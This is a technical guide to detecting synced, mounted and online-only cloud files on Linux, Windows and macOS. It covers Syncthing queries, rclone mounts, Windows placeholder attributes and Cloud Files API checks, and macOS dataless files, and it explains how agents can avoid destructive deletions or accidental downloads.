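On Linux, Dropbox's selective sync uses the command `dropbox exclude add`. In an example from Dropbox, the user excludes Documents/Personal and Media/Videos, which disappear from the disk until `dropbox exclude remove` restores them. `dropbox exclude list` shows the excluded folders, so it is worth running before concluding that a missing folder no longer exists.

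### Querying Syncthing and OneDrive on Linux

Syncthing accepts queries over a local web connection, normally on port 8384. Most queries require a key from its settings. The same key lets a program change the settings or undo local edits, so an agent that only needs information should use only GET requests, which read data. The settings include each folder's path, its type and whether the user has paused it. The type matters because Syncthing doesn't send local changes in a "receive only" folder to other devices, so a deletion there stays on this computer.

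For a single file, a program can use the request in Syncthing's *GET /rest/db/file*. A shortened reply for report.docx might look like this:

```
{"availability": [{"id": "ITZRNXE-..."}],
 "global": {"deleted": false, "version": ["523ITIE:1664345275"]},
 "local":  {"deleted": false, "version": ["523ITIE:1664345275"]}}
```

"Local" describes the file on this device, and "global" describes the newest version Syncthing knows of. The version field is a version vector. If the two entries differ, this device needs an update. If they match, the device has the newest known version, but that doesn't mean any other device has it.

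Syncthing treats the newest version of a file it knows of as the global one, even if that version has never left the computer. A user in the Syncthing forum thread *REST* found this out by unplugging a computer's network cable. The global and local counts both stood at 60 files before the test, and both rose to 61 when the user created a file. The user then edited a file and still saw no difference between its global and local entries.

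The availability list shows which other devices have the newest version, according to Syncthing's records. If the list is empty, this disk may hold the only copy of the latest work, and deleting the file could destroy it.

Totals for a whole folder can hide files that still need updating. A sample reply in Syncthing's manual shows a folder as 99.99% complete while 412 of its 7,823 items still need an update, because the percentage counts bytes and those items are small. The reply also has a field for the state of the other device, which is "paused" if that device has paused the folder and "unknown" if it isn't connected.

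If Syncthing has stopped, a query gets no reply. A health check that needs no key returns "OK" while the program is running. The user may have changed the port, so getting no reply on port 8384 doesn't prove that Syncthing is off.

The open-source OneDrive client can manage a folder without running continuously. With `--monitor` it watches the folder, but with `--sync` it syncs once and exits, so a user could run it every night from a timer. If an agent looked for a running client at noon, found none and deleted files from the folder, that night's sync would still delete the same files from OneDrive.

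According to openSUSE's manual, `--display-config` prints the client's settings, while `--display-sync-status` contacts OneDrive and reports pending changes. Adding `--dry-run` to a sync shows an agent what its edits would do without changing anything. The settings also affect whether local deletions reach OneDrive. In download-only mode the client doesn't send local changes, and in upload-only mode the user can tell it not to pass on deletions. One option to avoid is `--resync`, which discards the last synced state.

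ownCloud offers online-only files in its desktop app only on Windows, according to ownCloud's *Using the Virtual Filesystem*. An ownCloud folder on Linux therefore contains ordinary files, and a program has to find the sync root in the client's settings.

### Google Drive's two modes

Whether a file is in a mirrored or a streamed Google Drive location determines what happens to it when the app stops:

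| | Mirroring | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | In the cloud and in full on this disk | In the cloud, with recently used files in a local cache |
| What the user can sync this way | My Drive (the user's own files) and folders on this computer | My Drive, shared drives, other computers and backed-up USB devices |
| When the app isn't running | Files open as usual | Files are generally inaccessible |

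A mirrored file therefore looks normal while the app is off, but streamed files may seem to have disappeared. A script that compares today's listing with yesterday's could then wrongly report a mass deletion, the error Syncthing's marker is meant to prevent. Pausing has a smaller effect. On Macs that use Apple's File Provider system, which keeps cloud folders under ~/Library/CloudStorage, files that haven't been downloaded are inaccessible during a pause, according to Google's *Customize Drive for desktop settings*.

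People also use "mirrored" loosely. Hunter kept Google Drive in streaming mode, marked some folders "Available offline" and called them mirrored. Their content was on the disk, which was what the agent needed, but the folders were still part of the streamed drive, so a program that searched only for a mirrored My Drive folder would have missed them.

Switching from streaming to mirroring can bring existing files under sync management, because Google lets the user choose a mirror folder that already contains files. The app uploads any that aren't in the cloud. If a local file differs from its cloud version, the app keeps both. After the switch, the old streaming location contains a shortcut to the new folder, which gives the same files a second path.

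### Mounted cloud drives on Linux

Linux users can also attach cloud storage as a drive, using programs such as the open-source rclone. These programs use FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace), which lets an ordinary program supply the contents of a folder. When another program reads report.docx in that folder, rclone fetches it from the cloud, and when one deletes it, rclone deletes the cloud file. The laptop has no full second copy, although rclone can cache recent changes before uploading them.

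Unlike a synced folder, a mount is visible to the operating system. The `findmnt` command shows which filesystem a path belongs to:

```
$ findmnt -n -o SOURCE,FSTYPE -T ~/Cloud/report.docx
gdrive: fuse.rclone
```

The type "fuse.rclone" shows that rclone supplies the folder, and "gdrive:" is the user's name for the cloud account. For a file in a Dropbox or Syncthing folder, the same command usually gives a disk and an ordinary type such as ext4, as it does for files that no client manages, so an ordinary result doesn't rule out syncing. FUSE doesn't always mean cloud storage either, since Linux also uses it for some external disks and for folders on other computers.

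If the mount drops, ~/Cloud becomes an empty local folder. A program that saves report.docx there writes to the laptop's own disk without an error. When the mount returns, it covers the folder and hides the new file, which never reached the cloud. An agent should run `findmnt` again just before it writes, even if it checked at the start of the job.

A folder can be both mounted and synced. *Why switching .stfolder market from file to folder is bad idea* describes a user who had mounted cloud storage with rclone and synced it with Syncthing. The storage didn't keep empty folders, so Syncthing's .stfolder marker vanished at each remount and syncing stopped. While syncing worked, deleting a file in that folder would have removed it from the cloud storage through rclone and from the user's other devices through Syncthing. `findmnt` would have shown only the rclone mount.

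## Windows placeholders and pin states, from 2013

A synced file on Windows often has something on it to show that a client syncs it, unlike a file in an ordinary Dropbox or Syncthing folder on Linux. In Windows 8.1 (2013), the OneDrive client, then called SkyDrive, used placeholders, also known as "smart files", to list a user's whole cloud folder while storing only some of the files on the PC. According to Microsoft's *Placeholder files*, placeholders contained a file's metadata, plus a thumbnail if the file was a photo, and looked and behaved almost like local files.

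Choosing a smart file in the standard Windows Open dialog downloaded it. A program that read the disk directly had to recognise a smart file by its reparse point, a small record that NTFS, the usual Windows file system, attaches to a file or folder. Each reparse point has a tag identifying which part of Windows should handle the file, and smart files had their own tag.

Microsoft left smart files out of Windows 10 in 2015, then brought placeholders back in October 2017 with Windows 10 version 1709. That version also introduced the Cloud Files API, a set of functions that any company's sync client can use. The new placeholders have different tags, so a program that looks only for the Windows 8.1 tag doesn't recognise them.

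### How Windows fetches a placeholder's content

The Cloud Files API relies on cldflt.sys, a driver that sits between programs and the file system. When a program reads report.docx and the content isn't on the disk, the driver requests it from the sync client. The client downloads the data and the driver passes it to the program. After this delay, the program reads the file as it would any other. Microsoft calls this hydrating the file. Dehydrating it means removing the content from the disk but keeping the file's entry.

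Microsoft describes three states:

- A placeholder file is empty, and programs can read it only if the sync service is available.
- A full file has its content on the disk because a program opened it. Windows may remove the content again if it needs the space.
- A pinned full file has its content on the disk because the user asked for it, and it stays available offline.

In the API's own functions, "placeholder" has a broader meaning that includes downloaded files that still have their cloud reparse point.

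Reading a small part of a file can download all of it. If the client uses the "full" hydration policy, Windows fetches the whole file even when a program asks for one byte. Under the default policy, "progressive", Windows gives the program its data as soon as enough has arrived, then keeps downloading until the file is complete or the last program closes it. A program can set a policy too, and Windows applies whichever of the two is more thorough. A script that reads the first few bytes of every file to identify its type could download far more than it uses.

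Even listing a folder can start downloads. *ls/stat on OneDrive causes download of files* (Vinschen, 2024) replies to a report of this in Cygwin, a set of Unix tools for Windows. Cygwin sometimes reads a file to check whether it is executable. In the same discussion, Inglis quotes a suggestion to skip that check for extensions such as jpg.

Downloads can also fail. Windows notifies the user when a program downloads files in the background, and the user can then block further downloads by that program. The developer henry, who reported the outdated "Sync Pending" icon, also found that copying large folders of multi-gigabyte placeholders always failed. The logs showed only one automatic download for each copy operation. A moderator replied that the sync client should manage large downloads itself rather than rely on File Explorer to start them. An agent moving such a folder out of OneDrive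 should download everything first and check the copies before deleting the originals.

Windows also notifies the client when a program is about to delete a placeholder. In an earlier thread, Henry's *Cloud File API FAQ* (2025), deleting an empty folder from a test client's sync root produced a timeout error, 0x800701AA. The moderator thought the client probably had no code to answer the notification.

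### The attribute bits

Windows stores each file's attributes, such as "read-only" or "hidden", as bits in a single number. Six of these bits matter for cloud files. The meanings below come from Microsoft's *File Attributes*.

| Value | Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0x00080000 | PINNED | The user wants the content kept on this device |
| 0x00100000 | UNPINNED | The content should not stay on this device except while in use |
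| 0x00400000 | RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS | Some or all of the content is not on this device, and reading it will fetch it |
| 0x00001000 | OFFLINE | The content is not immediately available |
| 0x00000400 | REPARSE_POINT | The file or folder has a reparse point |
| 0x00000200 | SPARSE_FILE | The file is sparse, so the disk need not store all of its length |

PowerShell, the Windows command shell, can print the number for a file:

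```
'0x{0:X8}' -f [int](Get-Item C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\report.docx).Attributes
```

For an online-only OneDrive file, a typical result is 0x00501620. It is the sum of six attributes:

```
  0x00400000   RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS
  0x00100000   UNPINNED
  0x00001000   OFFLINE
  0x00000400   REPARSE_POINT
  0x00000200   SPARSE_FILE
+ 0x00000020   ARCHIVE
------------
  0x00501620
```

ARCHIVE is an old mark for files that need backing up, and many ordinary files have it.

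To find out whether reading a file will cause a download, a program should test RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS. Only code running in the Windows kernel, such as a driver, can set that bit. OFFLINE is weaker evidence because anyone can set it with a command. The two pin bits record what the user wants, which may not have happened yet. For example, a large video that the user has just pinned can have both PINNED and RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS until the download finishes.

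On a folder, RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS means some of its entries are not on the device. Listing the folder makes the client fetch them, so a recursive search can need the network before it opens any files.

### Why two programs see different attributes

Many programs get a different number for the same online-only file, 0x00500020:

```
  0x00400000   RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS
  0x00100000   UNPINNED
+ 0x00000020   ARCHIVE
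------------
  0x00500020
```

In the forum thread *Exclude offline files broken with OneDrive?*, a user of the backup program Duplicati showed that PowerShell and a small C# program returned different file attributes. PowerShell returned 0x501620, while the C# program returned 0x500020, which lacks OFFLINE, REPARSE_POINT and SPARSE_FILE. These three attributes appeared when the user switched the C# program to a mode that exposes placeholders. Duplicati had the same problem, so its option to leave offline files out of a backup could not rely on the OFFLINE bit.

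Windows hides these attributes because many programs wrongly treat every reparse point as a symbolic link, an entry that only points to another file or folder. For example, in *IsDir doesn't work with Windows OneDrive* (2017), a user found that the programming language Go reported OneDrive folders as links. Go's code treated anything with the REPARSE_POINT bit as a link.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which programs can see these reparse points. Its guide for sync client developers says that Windows always hides them, except from sync clients and programs stored under %systemroot% (normally C:\Windows). But Microsoft's page on the function that changes the setting says that "most Windows applications see exposed placeholders by default."

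The available tests support the first account. In January 2020, Sun reported in *Expose placeholder reparse points in Windows* that Windows hid the placeholder details from python.exe and from Sun's own simple test program, but showed them to cmd.exe and powershell.exe. Those last two are part of Windows and are stored under C:\Windows, while people usually install Python elsewhere. The statement about "most" applications may date from earlier versions. A user in *Win 10 1903 update broke OneDrive compatibility* (2019) wrote that hiding became the default outside %systemroot% with version 1903.

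A program can ask Windows which mode it is in, but the answer may not help. When Vinschen tried this in Cygwin, Windows returned 0, meaning "application default", without indicating what the default was. Vinschen concluded that a program should set the mode itself. In Python, this takes one extra call:

```
import ctypes
path = r"C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\report.docx"
ctypes.windll.ntdll.RtlSetProcessPlaceholderCompatibilityMode(2)  # 2 = expose
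print(hex(ctypes.windll.kernel32.GetFileAttributesW(path)))
```

The call needs Windows 10 version 1803 or later and affects the whole program, including any library that mishandles reparse points. A similar function changes the mode for a single thread, so a program can make its check and then restore the old setting.

Without such a call, a downloaded file can look ordinary. While report.docx is online-only, the shorter number still includes RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS, so even a program in the hidden mode can tell that the content is elsewhere. Downloading the file clears that bit. If the user hasn't pinned the file, hiding the reparse point can then leave only 0x00000020, the same number as for a document that no client manages.

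### What Python and PowerShell do

Sun asked Python's developers to expose placeholders, at least while reading a file's attributes. One of them, Steve Dower, rejected the request and said the feature belonged in a separate library. Python scripts therefore still have to change the mode themselves.

Python's *stat* module supplies names for interpreting file attributes, but they are a poor match for this job. It has names for OFFLINE, REPARSE_POINT and SPARSE_FILE, which Windows hides from Python, and none for the pin bits or RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS, which Python can see. A script can use the number directly:

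```
import os
needs_download = bool(os.stat(path).st_file_attributes & 0x00400000)
```

Windows PowerShell 5 comes with Windows and gets the full attributes because of where the program is stored. PowerShell 6 and 7 are separate programs, normally stored outside C:\Windows. According to *Handling of Offline files in long-term backups*, another Duplicati thread, PowerShell's developers turned on the exposing mode, as Duplicati's did. Sun says they did this to keep the new version compatible with PowerShell 5. PowerShell 7 should therefore show 0x00501620 where an unmodified Python script shows 0x00500020. An agent that uses both tools could see both numbers for one file and wrongly conclude that its state had changed.

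Python and PowerShell now both enter OneDrive folders when they work through a directory tree. In *Normalise handling of reparse points on Windows*, Dower changed Python so that only real symbolic links count as links. PowerShell's *v7.0.0-preview.1* (2019) made the same correction for OneDrive placeholders, and *7.2.0-preview.6* (2021) reworked OneDrive support in Remove-Item, the delete command. These changes make searches more complete, but they also mean a recursive delete that starts above the OneDrive folder can continue into it.

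### Pinning and freeing space with attrib

The Windows command `attrib` displays and changes file attributes. It is stored under C:\Windows, so it sees placeholders in full. `attrib report.docx` prints a letter for each attribute, including O for offline, P for pinned and U for unpinned. Microsoft lists a command for each OneDrive state:

| OneDrive state | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | `attrib +p report.docx` | Pins the file, and OneDrive downloads it if necessary |
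| Locally available | `attrib -p report.docx` | Removes the pin and leaves the content on the disk for now |
| Online-only | `attrib +u report.docx` | Unpins the file, and OneDrive removes the content from the disk |

`attrib -p` doesn't download anything. To make an online-only file locally available, the user has to pin it first and then remove the pin.

`attrib +u` frees space without deleting the file because it changes only an attribute. The sync client receives notice of the change and then dehydrates the file. The name, size and reparse point stay in the folder, so the client detects no deletion to sync.

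The client removes the local content after `attrib +u` has finished. A script that runs the command and immediately measures free space may find no change, and if the client has stopped, the content can stay on the disk until the client restarts. A client can also allow Windows to dehydrate files on its own, but only files the client has marked as in sync, which protects edits it hasn't uploaded yet. A program can confirm that the content is gone by checking that RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS is set.

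A successful `attrib +u` doesn't show that a client manages the file. File systems silently ignore attributes they don't support, and an unmanaged NTFS file has no client to act on the attribute. Microsoft describes the `/s` option as applying a change to matching files in all subfolders, so using it with `+p` at the top of a large OneDrive folder could start downloading everything in the account.

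### Testing the file and testing the folder

The Cloud Files API has one test that checks a file's marks and another that checks its location, and the two can give different answers for the same file.

The file-level test is described in Microsoft's *CfGetPlaceholderStateFromAttributeTag function (cfapi.h)*. A program supplies the file's attributes and its reparse tag, and the function returns a number made up of these states:

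| Value | State | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0x00 | NO_STATES | Not a placeholder |
| 0x01 | PLACEHOLDER | A cloud placeholder, with or without its content |
| 0x02 | SYNC_ROOT | The top folder of a sync root |
| 0x04 | ESSENTIAL_PROP_PRESENT | The placeholder has an essential property in its property store |
| 0x08 | IN_SYNC | Marked as matching the cloud |
| 0x10 | PARTIAL | The content isn't ready for programs to use |
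| 0x20 | PARTIALLY_ON_DISK | Some or all of the content is missing from the disk |

A downloaded, in-sync file would give 0x09 (PLACEHOLDER plus IN_SYNC). An online-only file would give 0x39, which adds PARTIALLY_ON_DISK and the PARTIAL flag that always comes with it. PARTIAL can also appear without PARTIALLY_ON_DISK, for instance when a file has finished downloading but the client hasn't yet verified its content.

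If the function can't interpret its input, it returns 0xffffffff. A program has to check for this value first, because all its bits are set and testing only the IN_SYNC bit would make the error look like a file that is in sync.

This test can also fail if Windows hides the reparse point from the program. The program then has no cloud tag to supply, and the function will probably return NO_STATES for a real placeholder.

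For the folder-level test, a program supplies only a full path. Microsoft's *CfGetSyncRootInfoByPath function (cfapi.h)* explains that the function fails if the file isn't under a cloud files sync root. In Python, the test looks like this:

```
import ctypes
path = r"C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\report.docx"
buf = ctypes.create_string_buffer(4096)
size = ctypes.c_ulong()
hr = ctypes.WinDLL("CldApi.dll").CfGetSyncRootInfoByPath(
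    path, 0, buf, len(buf), ctypes.byref(size))
print(hr == 0)   # True: the path is under a sync root
```

The 0 after the path selects basic information. A program can also request details of the sync client, including its name. If the call fails, the program needs to check the error code, because a mistyped path also causes a failure.

The folder-level test is better for finding out whether a client manages a path, because clients sync folders, including files they have not yet marked. A new document saved in the OneDrive folder is an ordinary file until OneDrive uploads it and turns it into a placeholder. Until then, the file-level test returns NO_STATES even though OneDrive already manages the file, while the folder-level test succeeds.

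Placeholder marks can also remain after their sync client is removed. In *Removing reparse points* (2024), a user had removed OneDrive because it was keeping another company's backup service from copying files. The backups still failed, and the service's support staff blamed leftover reparse points, which they described as links to the files that only Microsoft could remove. This explanation repeats the confusion with symbolic links and overlooks CfRevertPlaceholder, a function that turns a placeholder back into a regular file. After such a removal, an agent's file-level test could report a placeholder even though nothing syncs any more.

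The folder-level test can also give a false positive. Microsoft warns that if its sample sync client crashes, the client's sync root may stay registered with Windows. That root could then pass the test even though no working client is syncing it.

### Managed files without placeholder data

Saving a document can remove its marks. Many programs save by writing the new version to a temporary file and then giving that file the original's name, so that a crash halfway through doesn't ruin the document. This replaces the placeholder with a normal file. The developer in Henry's thread found that a placeholder's metadata had disappeared after such a save and asked whether Microsoft intended this. The moderator, Danny Nguyen, confirmed that replacing a placeholder removes its reparse point, along with the client's stored version information.

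Nguyen advised that the client should treat the result as a new local edit, upload it, convert the file back to a placeholder and mark it as in sync. Until then, report.docx has no placeholder marks, and its latest content may exist only on this disk. An agent relying on the file-level test would take it for an unmanaged file just when deleting it could do the most damage. The folder-level test doesn't have this problem because the folder hasn't changed.

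Both tests miss clients that don't use the Cloud Files API. Syncthing keeps ordinary files and folders on Windows, as it does on Linux, so a program has to look for Syncthing's settings. Dropbox has used the API on some PCs and plain folders on others. The cldflt.sys driver works only on NTFS volumes, so a synced folder on a USB drive with another file system can't contain these placeholders.

Hard links, a rarer problem, give one file a second path, and an edit through either path changes the same content. Windows normally forbids hard links to placeholders, but a client can allow them, including links from outside the sync root. An edit through the outside path would then reach the cloud, although nothing in that path suggests that a client manages the file.

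A failed folder-level test shows only that no client has registered the location with the Cloud Files API. An agent still has to look for clients that work in other ways.

### What the in-sync state proves

Microsoft defines IN_SYNC to mean that a placeholder's content is in sync with the cloud, but the client sets the mark by calling CfSetInSyncState. Windows clears the mark whenever the file's data changes. The client can also have Windows clear it on changes to the read-only, system and hidden attributes and the creation and last-modified times.

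A client could turn the mark on too late:

1. The client uploads report.docx.
2. The owner saves another change, and Windows turns the mark off.
3. The client, unaware of the change, marks the file as in sync.

The file would now have the mark even though its latest edit is only on the laptop. To prevent this, the client can give Windows the USN (update sequence number) of the version it uploaded. The USN changes when the file does, and Windows sets the mark only if the number is still the same. This check is optional, so another program can't tell from the mark whether the client used it.

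If IN_SYNC is off, an agent should assume that the local file may contain work that the cloud lacks. The cause could be only a changed attribute, but it could also be an hour of edits that haven't been uploaded. The agent should wait until the client has synced the file before freeing its space or replacing it.

If IN_SYNC is on, the client has marked the file as matching the cloud copy, and Windows has detected no edit to the local data since. The cloud copy may have changed in the meantime. Suppose a laptop goes offline with report.docx marked as in sync, and a colleague then rewrites the document online. The file on the laptop is now out of date, but it stays marked as in sync because its local data hasn't changed. Even when the laptop is online, the client can't act on the change until the cloud service notifies it.

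The mark also doesn't identify which version of the file the two sides agreed on. Nguyen points out that the Cloud Files API is not a full sync engine and leaves version tracking and conflicts to the client. An agent that needs to know whether the cloud has a newer version must query the cloud service.

IN_SYNC doesn't make a file safe to delete, either, because the deletion will reach the matching cloud copy too.

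### Desktop, Documents and Pictures

On many Windows PCs, the folders people use most are inside OneDrive. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Previewing Folder Move Feature for OneDrive for Business Users* (2018) reported in June that Microsoft was about to preview Known Folder Move. Known folders are standard locations, such as Desktop and Documents, that Windows finds through a stored pointer rather than a fixed path. The feature moves their contents into OneDrive and updates the pointers to the new locations.

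Known Folder Move covers Desktop, Documents, Pictures, Screenshots and Camera Roll, according to Microsoft's *Redirect and move Windows known folders to OneDrive*. Redmondmag also listed Downloads, but Microsoft doesn't. Microsoft's *Back up your folders with OneDrive*, written for ordinary users, adds Music and Videos and calls the feature folder backup. Despite that name, the folders sync, so deleting a file from Desktop also deletes its synced copies, as in any other synced folder.

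The user may not know about this. An organisation can move the folders without user action, leave out the notification afterwards, and stop the user from turning the feature off. Checking the path is therefore more reliable than asking "do you use OneDrive?"

Programs should ask Windows where a known folder is. In PowerShell:

```
[Environment]::GetFolderPath('MyDocuments')
C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Documents
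```

A script that assumes the Documents folder is at C:\Users\Ana\Documents could look in an empty folder, or save report.docx where the owner won't find it and OneDrive won't sync it. The script can instead ask Windows for the folder's path and run the folder-level test on that path.

PowerShell keeps some of its content in the Documents folder, where OneDrive syncs it automatically, and this has caused trouble for its developers. Microsoft (2025) announced plans to move that content elsewhere after long-standing requests from users.

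A user's desktop can appear empty while the files still exist elsewhere. If a user's folders already point to one organisation's OneDrive and a second organisation redirects them to its own, Windows shows new, empty folders. The files stay in the first organisation's OneDrive until the user moves them by hand. Microsoft also describes a case in which a group policy interferes with moving the folders to OneDrive and produces error 0x80070005. The files may then be in folders of the same name inside OneDrive, while the original locations are empty.

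Turning folder backup off also moves files. The user chooses whether to keep them only in OneDrive, which removes them from the computer, or only on the PC, which removes them from OneDrive. Online-only files can't move to the PC until the user downloads them, so the move can stop with some files still in OneDrive. An agent asked to "turn off OneDrive backup" needs to know which outcome the user wants and whether another device still depends on the cloud copies.

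## macOS stub files, File Provider and dataless files, from 2011

Apple launched iCloud in October 2011, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *From Cyberdog to dataless files* (2023). iCloud Drive, which gives users a cloud folder in the Finder, followed with OS X Yosemite in 2014. Like Windows, macOS can list a cloud file without storing its content, but how to detect such a file depends on the version. Before macOS Sonoma (2023), iCloud replaced an online-only file with a small hidden file under another name. In Sonoma and later, the file keeps its name and gains a flag.

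### iCloud's hidden stub files

When a Mac is short of space, macOS can remove a file's local content, which Mac developers call evicting the file. Before Sonoma, evicting report.docx replaced it with a hidden stub in the same folder, named .report.docx.icloud. The stub kept the original's attributes and was typically under 200 bytes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*. Even older versions of macOS named the stub .report.docx-tef.icloud, according to *iCloud Drive Switches to Dataless Files*. The Finder displayed the stub under the file's original name, with a cloud icon.

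Other programs had no such help. In May 2023 the developer Thomas Clement, quoted in *Getting Ready for Dataless Files*, called `stat`, the standard function for reading a file's details, on a file that wasn't on the Mac. The result was a "no such file" error, most likely because the only thing on the disk was a stub with a different name. On an older Mac, an agent that can't find report.docx should therefore look for .report.docx.icloud before it creates a new file. This command lists the stubs in iCloud's folders:

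```
find ~/Library/Mobile\ Documents -name '.*.icloud'
```

On Sonoma or later the command should find nothing, however many files are online-only.

### File Provider and dataless files

Only iCloud used the stub files, and other companies connected to macOS in their own ways. Apple's File Provider framework gave them a common method. A company supplies an extension that exchanges files with its servers, and macOS shows the files in the Finder. Apple has encouraged companies to use the framework since 2021, and iCloud Drive adopted it fully in Sonoma, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *File Provider and cloud services* (2026). Most major services now use it.

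Apple calls each separate collection of files a domain. A work account and a personal account would normally be two domains, and Apple's *Synchronizing files using file provider extensions* explains that macOS runs a separate copy of the extension for each. According to Borrill, a single background process, fileproviderd, handles placeholders and conflicts for iCloud, Dropbox and OneDrive.

Under this system, an online-only file is a dataless file. It keeps its name, size and other metadata on the disk but no content, so a listing still shows its full size. The Eclectic Light Company reports that evicting a folder of files in Sonoma reduced the space they took up to less than 100 KB, or just over 3 KB each.

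### Where to look for sync roots

| Location | What is there |
|---|---|
| ~/Library/Mobile Documents/com~apple~CloudDocs | The user's iCloud Drive folder |
| Other folders in ~/Library/Mobile Documents | Files that individual apps keep in iCloud |
| ~/Library/CloudStorage | Folders from OneDrive, Dropbox, Google Drive and other File Provider clients |
| ~/Desktop and ~/Documents | Local files, unless iCloud or another service syncs these folders |

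An agent that checks only the iCloud Drive folder, com~apple~CloudDocs, would miss the files that apps keep in folders beside it. WhatsApp, for example, keeps its backups in 57T9237FN3~net~whatsapp~WhatsApp. The location test can also match files the user has already deleted, because in Sonoma iCloud Drive's Trash moved to ~/Library/Mobile Documents/.Trash.

Desktop and Documents are harder, because their paths look the same whether or not they sync. If the owner turns on iCloud's option for these folders, report.docx is still at ~/Documents/report.docx.

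The owner may not have noticed the move to iCloud either. In *iCloud moving documents and desktop files*, Michael complained that everything in the Desktop and Documents folders had moved to iCloud after an upgrade to macOS Tahoe (2025). A separate backup service then found nothing left to upload. Another user replied that iCloud is meant to hold a complete copy of these folders. Whether the Mac also holds one depends on the Optimise Mac Storage setting. *How to keep to keep iCloud Drive files downloaded on your Mac*, from Tom's Guide, explains that with this setting on, macOS evicts files from both folders when space runs low.

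iCloud isn't the only service that can do this. In June 2024 Apple let other companies' clients sync Desktop and Documents, according to Apple's *File Provider updates*. The same update let File Provider clients keep their local files on external disks. So a folder on a USB drive can be sync-managed, and a Documents folder that iCloud doesn't manage may belong to some other client.

### Reading the dataless flag

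macOS stores a set of flags for each file in a number called st_flags. The flag for a dataless file is SF_DATALESS, with the value 0x40000000. The `stat` command can print the whole number in hexadecimal:

```
$ stat -f '%Xf' ~/Documents/report.docx
40000020
```

Here 0x40000000 means dataless and 0x20 means compressed, another of the file's flags. Because several flags can be on at once, a program should test the one bit and not compare the whole number. In Python:

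```
import os
path = "/Users/ana/Documents/report.docx"
dataless = bool(os.stat(path).st_flags & 0x40000000)
```

For a person at the keyboard, `ls -lO` prints the flags as words, such as "compressed,dataless".

*icloud-tools* (icanhasjonas, 2026), a command-line program for iCloud Drive, uses another test. It treats a file as dataless if its size is above zero but the space allocated to it is zero. The flag is more direct evidence, since other files, such as sparse ones, can also take up less space than their size suggests.

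### Checks that cause downloads

Reading a dataless file normally makes macOS download its content, which Apple calls materialising the file. *Getting Ready for Dataless Files* quotes Apple's technical note TN3150, in which Apple asks developers to avoid materialising files unnecessarily.

`stat` can use the network even though it doesn't need a file's content, because folders can be dataless too. TN3150 warns that `stat` and a related function, `getattrlist`, materialise any dataless folders on the way to the file. If report.docx is in ~/Documents/Archive/2019, and both Archive and 2019 are dataless, macOS has to fetch both folders before it can check the file's flag. One such check takes little time, but a script that checks every file in a large archive may have to wait for many folders, or fail halfway if the connection drops.

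Programs can turn this behaviour off. Apple's *chflags.2*, a manual page for file flags, explains that macOS materialises a file according to the policy of the thread or process that opens it. The function that changes the policy is `setiopolicy_np`, which Python can call like this:

```
import ctypes, os
path = "/Users/ana/Documents/Archive/2019/report.docx"
libc = ctypes.CDLL(None, use_errno=True)
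if libc.setiopolicy_np(3, 0, 1) != 0:   # dataless files, this process, off
    raise OSError(ctypes.get_errno(), "could not change the policy")
print(bool(os.stat(path).st_flags & 0x40000000))
```

If a parent folder is dataless, `stat` should now fail instead of fetching it. The script can then report that checking the path requires a download and let the user decide whether to proceed.

icanhasjonas found that rsync, a copying program, stopped at dataless files with the error "Resource deadlock avoided". An agent in a Linux sandbox can get the same error when it reads a Mac's files. The wording doesn't indicate that the file hasn't been downloaded, so it is easy to assume the file is damaged or locked.

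To find a phrase without downloading everything, an agent can use Spotlight, the Mac's search system. The Eclectic Light Company's *What gets synced in iCloud Drive?* (2026) explains that macOS indexes a file once it is on the Mac, and that the index should remain usable after eviction. This command searches it:

```
mdfind -onlyin ~/Documents "renewal date"
```

The indexes don't sync between Macs, so a search may miss a file that contains the phrase if that file has never been on this Mac.

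### Why the flag doesn't show who manages the file

SF_DATALESS answers one question: is the content on this disk? Using it to test for sync management gives wrong answers in both directions.

| report.docx | SF_DATALESS | Does a sync client manage the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Online-only in iCloud Drive | On | Yes |
| Downloaded in iCloud Drive | Off | Yes |
| Just saved in a synced Documents folder, not yet uploaded | Off | Yes |
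| In a folder that nothing syncs | Off | No |
| Left behind as a dataless entry after its client has gone | On | No |

If Optimise Mac Storage is off, iCloud keeps everything downloaded. An agent could then check every file in ~/Documents, find no dataless flag and wrongly conclude that the folder is not synced.

### Asking macOS about an iCloud file

For iCloud, a program can ask about management directly. macOS offers a set of named values, or keys, for any file's URL (here, its local address in the form that Mac programs use). Apple's *URLResourceKey* lists them, including one for whether an item is in iCloud storage. Apple has offered this kind of information since OS X 10.7, released in 2011, according to Apple's *iCloud Metadata Attributes*, so it is older than either the later stub names or the dataless flag. In Swift, Apple's programming language, a check looks like this:

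```
import Foundation
let url = URL(fileURLWithPath: "/Users/ana/Documents/report.docx")
let v = try url.resourceValues(forKeys: [
    .isUbiquitousItemKey,
    .ubiquitousItemDownloadingStatusKey,
    .ubiquitousItemIsUploadedKey])
print(v.isUbiquitousItem ?? false)
print(v.ubiquitousItemDownloadingStatus?.rawValue ?? "none")
print(v.ubiquitousItemIsUploaded ?? false)
```

"Ubiquitous" is Apple's word for an item in iCloud. The download status comes back as a long string, of which only the ending matters:

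| In iCloud? | Download status | Uploaded? | What it means for report.docx |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | Current | true | The Mac has the newest version it knows of, and so does iCloud |
| true | Current | false | The Mac may have work that iCloud lacks |
| true | Downloaded | true | The Mac's copy is out of date |
| true | NotDownloaded | true | The file is online-only |
| false | none | false | The file isn't in iCloud, though another client may manage it |

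Apple's *downloaded* status is easy to misread. It means that a local copy exists "but it is stale", and that macOS will fetch the newest version as soon as it can. An agent that starts editing a file with this status would be working on old text and could create a conflict.

Apple's *NSMetadataUbiquitousItemDownloadingStatusCurrent* defines "current" as the most up-to-date version "known to this device", a limit much like that of the in-sync state on Windows.

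Other keys cover unresolved conflicts, upload errors, whether the user has paused syncing for the item, and whether macOS excludes it from syncing. Only an excluded file can be inside an iCloud folder and not sync. There are also keys for an item's sharing status and the user's role and permissions.

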